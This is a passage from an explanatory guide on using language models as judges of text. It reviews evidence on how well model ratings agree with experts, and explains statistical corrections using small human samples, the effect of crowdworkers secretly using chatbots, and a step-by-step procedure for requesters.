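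Some of the same critics have since written a checklist of 45 questions to improve how people use models as judges (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026, *LLJ Cards*). The questions cover what the ratings are for, whether the concept should be evaluated at all, how the researchers chose the criteria, which prompts they tried, and what harm a wrong result could do.

### The evidence in their favour

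Models do best when the question is specific. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, includes 29,511 judgements of whether an answer met a particular criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model from Google, with those labels. The model's F1 score was 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 when compared with one another. On this task, a requester would lose little by replacing one physician with the model. But a physician first had to decide what counted as a good answer, and the model only checked whether answers met those criteria.

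A model's ratings can also agree with experts' ratings when a crowd's do not. Narayanan had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, score SummEval's 1,600 summaries. Its scores' correlation with the experts' average ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 on the four criteria, compared with 0.07 or less for the crowd's average. A single expert's correlation with the other two ranged from 0.60 to 0.93, though the experts had seen one another's scores, which raised their agreement. Even if a clerical error explains the crowd's low correlation, it would not affect the comparison between the model and the experts.

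However, the instructions given to a model judge can distort its ratings. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, two newer open models agreed fairly well with SummEval's experts on three criteria (alpha 0.48 to 0.64), but not on fluency (−0.42 and −0.11). The researchers had told the models to check for formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case, which may be why the models marked them down. A requester who tested the models only on the other three criteria would have missed the problem with fluency.

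Models usually agree less with people when the question is broad or a matter of taste. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which used questions about culture, models agreed with people 88 percent as much as people agreed with each other on whether an answer did the task well, but only 58 and 66 percent as much on two more subjective criteria. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists and leading models compare the same chatbots' answers. The models mostly agreed with the specialists about which chatbot was best, but not about the order of the rest. The models' comparisons also showed bigger differences between the chatbots than the specialists' did. Combining several models into a jury did not help, and the jury's average correlation with the specialists was about zero.

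Claims that a model judges better than people need care, because two common mistakes favour the model. He et al. show both using ratings of text about software.

The first mistake is to give the model an easier target than people get. Researchers often compare a model with the median of several people's scores, but compare people only with one another. The median is steadier than any one person's scores, so it's easier to match. When the six raters scored how well the commit messages explained the reason for a change, GPT-4's agreement with their median was 0.75. That is higher than the raters' agreement with one another (0.69), but lower than their agreement when He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five (0.78).

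The second mistake is to single out the items on which people disagreed. Researchers picked those items because human agreement on them was low, so any outside rater will look good by comparison. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at judging content. In a test by He and colleagues, a person then took the model's place, and two other raters determined which summaries were disputed. The person's lead was 0.48 for code in one programming language and 0.39 in another, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo in the same test.

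With a fair baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored below people in all nine overall comparisons. On the reasons for code changes, for example, they scored 0.60 to 0.64, against 0.78 for people. They were not consistently better than the older GPT-4 models, which suggests that their lower scores aren't due to a lack of general ability. Each group of raters has its own habits, such as how readily it gives a 5, and a model can't learn these from the instructions alone. Stronger models released since then would face the same difficulty.

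### Correcting a model with a small human sample

A requester who needs an average, such as the share of good answers in a large set, can let a model rate everything and use people to measure its error. The simplest method has four steps:

1. The model labels every item.
2. The requester picks a random sample of items, and people label those too.
3. The requester calculates the average gap between the model's labels and the human ones on the sample.
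4. The requester subtracts that gap from the model's average on all items.

With $\bar{m}$ for the model's average and $\bar{h}$ for the human one, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m}_{\text{all}} - (\bar{m}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose the model rates 62 percent of 10,000 answers as good. On a sample of 100, it rates 60 percent as good, while people rate 50 percent as good. The model's figure is 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 52 percent. The method can still work when the model is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias.

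If the model is reasonably accurate, the correction also gives a more precise estimate than a small sample of human labels would alone. Suppose the model's labels differ from the human labels on 14 of the 100 answers, with 12 rated good only by the model and two only by people. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 10 points for the 100 human labels alone. But if the labels differ on 30 answers (20 and 10), the margin is nearly 11 points, and the requester would do better to use only the human labels.

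Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, improve on the simple method in two ways. They give the model's labels an adjustable weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{h}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{m}_{\text{all}} - \bar{m}_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, this is the same formula rearranged, and the example again gives 50 + 2, or 52 percent. With $\lambda$ at 0, the formula doesn't use the model and gives 50 percent. The method picks the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor model should not make the estimate worse in a large sample.

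They also use the model's stated confidence in each label to choose which items people label, selecting more of those with low confidence. To keep this from skewing the average, they weight each human label by the inverse of its item's chance of selection, so a label for an item with a one in four chance counts four times.

Gligorić and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o's labels and 500 human labels. A gain of 30 percent means that the 500 human labels were as useful as 650. The last column shows how often a 90 percent confidence interval based on the model alone contained the right answer.

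| What the researchers estimated | Gain, simple correction | Gain, improved method | Model alone: interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on politeness | −17% | 30% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | −8% | 319% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and a headline's stance on global warming | 14% | 103% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news articles | 21% | 30% | 2% |
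| Share of right-leaning news articles | 61% | 64% | 90% |

For the climate headlines, using the model's labels alone gave a result in the wrong direction, even though the model agreed with people more closely on these headlines than on the other two kinds of text.

When Baumann and colleagues tested this correction method and a similar one, false positives fell to the expected level, but the share of real effects missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Thousands of uncorrected labels can give a misleadingly narrow margin of error. Correction widens it, which makes small effects harder to detect. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected estimate can be more precise than one from human ratings alone if the judge is accurate enough.

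*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when an LLM judge is used to compare two systems, a correction measured on one may not suit the other. If the judge scores system A 10 points too high but system B only 2 points too high, applying A's correction to both makes B look 8 points worse than it is. It is safer to have people rate a sample of each system's outputs.

### When the human sample isn't human

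The method fails if the people in the sample secretly use a chatbot. Suppose 40 percent of the "human" labels in the first example come from the same model. People would then appear to call 54 percent of the answers good ($0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 60$). The gap would fall from 10 points to 6, and the estimate would rise from 52 to 56 percent.

| Share of "human" labels from the model | Answers people appear to call good | Measured gap | Corrected estimate |
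|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10 points | 52% |
| 9% | 50.9% | 9.1 points | 52.9% |
| One third | 53.3% | 6.7 points | 55.3% |
| 40% | 54% | 6 points | 56% |
| All | 60% | 0 | 62% |

In the last row, the model seems to agree perfectly with people. The estimate can be even further off if workers use a different chatbot. If that chatbot calls 90 percent of the answers good and supplies 40 percent of the workers' labels, people appear to call 66 percent good. The estimate then becomes 68 percent, which is further from the truth than the model's uncorrected 62 percent.

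Copied labels also make the wrong answer look more certain, because they reduce the disagreement from which the requester calculates the margin of error. If the requester sampled 1,000 answers instead of 100 and found disagreements in the same proportions, the estimate would be 56 percent with a margin of about 1.8 points, a range that excludes the true value of 52 percent.

Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge the problem and used human labels collected before chatbots were widespread. A requester who needs new labels can't do that, but the sample is small enough to collect under supervision, even if supervising all 10,000 ratings would be far too expensive.

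### A procedure for requesters

1. **Decide whether the task needs human judgement.** Ask what would be wrong with an excellent answer from a model. If the only objection is that it might contain mistakes, use a model and check it. If the answer has to show what a person knows, thinks or prefers, use people.

2. **Choose who does it.** Hire experts where a profession has a standard, and ordinary readers where the question is what readers like. When a few dozen people are enough and a chatbot would ruin the result, collect the answers in person or in a live session. For an average over thousands of items, combine a model with a supervised human sample.

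3. **Set a rule on model use and state it.** Velutharambath and colleagues advise giving examples of what is allowed and what isn't. "You may use a spellchecker but not a chatbot" is clearer than "do not use AI". Where some use is allowed, ask people which tool they used and for what, and promise that an honest answer won't cost them their fee.

4. **Pay for the time the work really takes.** Include reading the instructions, and allow for careful workers. If the typical person needs 12 minutes, a rate of $15 an hour gives a fee of $3, but someone who takes 18 minutes then earns only $10 an hour. A fee of $4.50 would pay that person properly.

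5. **Pilot it.** Try the task on a small group, ask what confused them, and correct the instructions and the fee. Give the task to several chatbots as well, to learn what their answers look like. If a model will do the rating, choose the model and prompt at this stage and record the choice before the main study. Changing them after seeing the results invites the kind of error that Baumann and colleagues found.

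6. **Log how people and models produce the answers.** Tell workers what the page records, such as pasting, typing and time spent. These records are useful even where model use is allowed, because they show how much people relied on it. For a model, keep the exact version, date, prompt and settings, which *LLJ Cards* also asks researchers to report.

7. **Report exclusions.** Write the criteria before looking at the results. Then publish how many answers each criterion removed, and whether those workers received their pay.

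8. **Rerun the analysis with and without the suspect answers.** Suppose 60 of 300 answers look suspicious, and support for a policy is 58 percent with them and 57 percent without. The doubt hardly matters. If support falls to 49 percent without them, the majority depends on answers that may not be anyone's opinion, and the requester should publish both figures. The smaller dataset isn't automatically the better one, since the filter may have removed honest people who write well or paste from their own notes.
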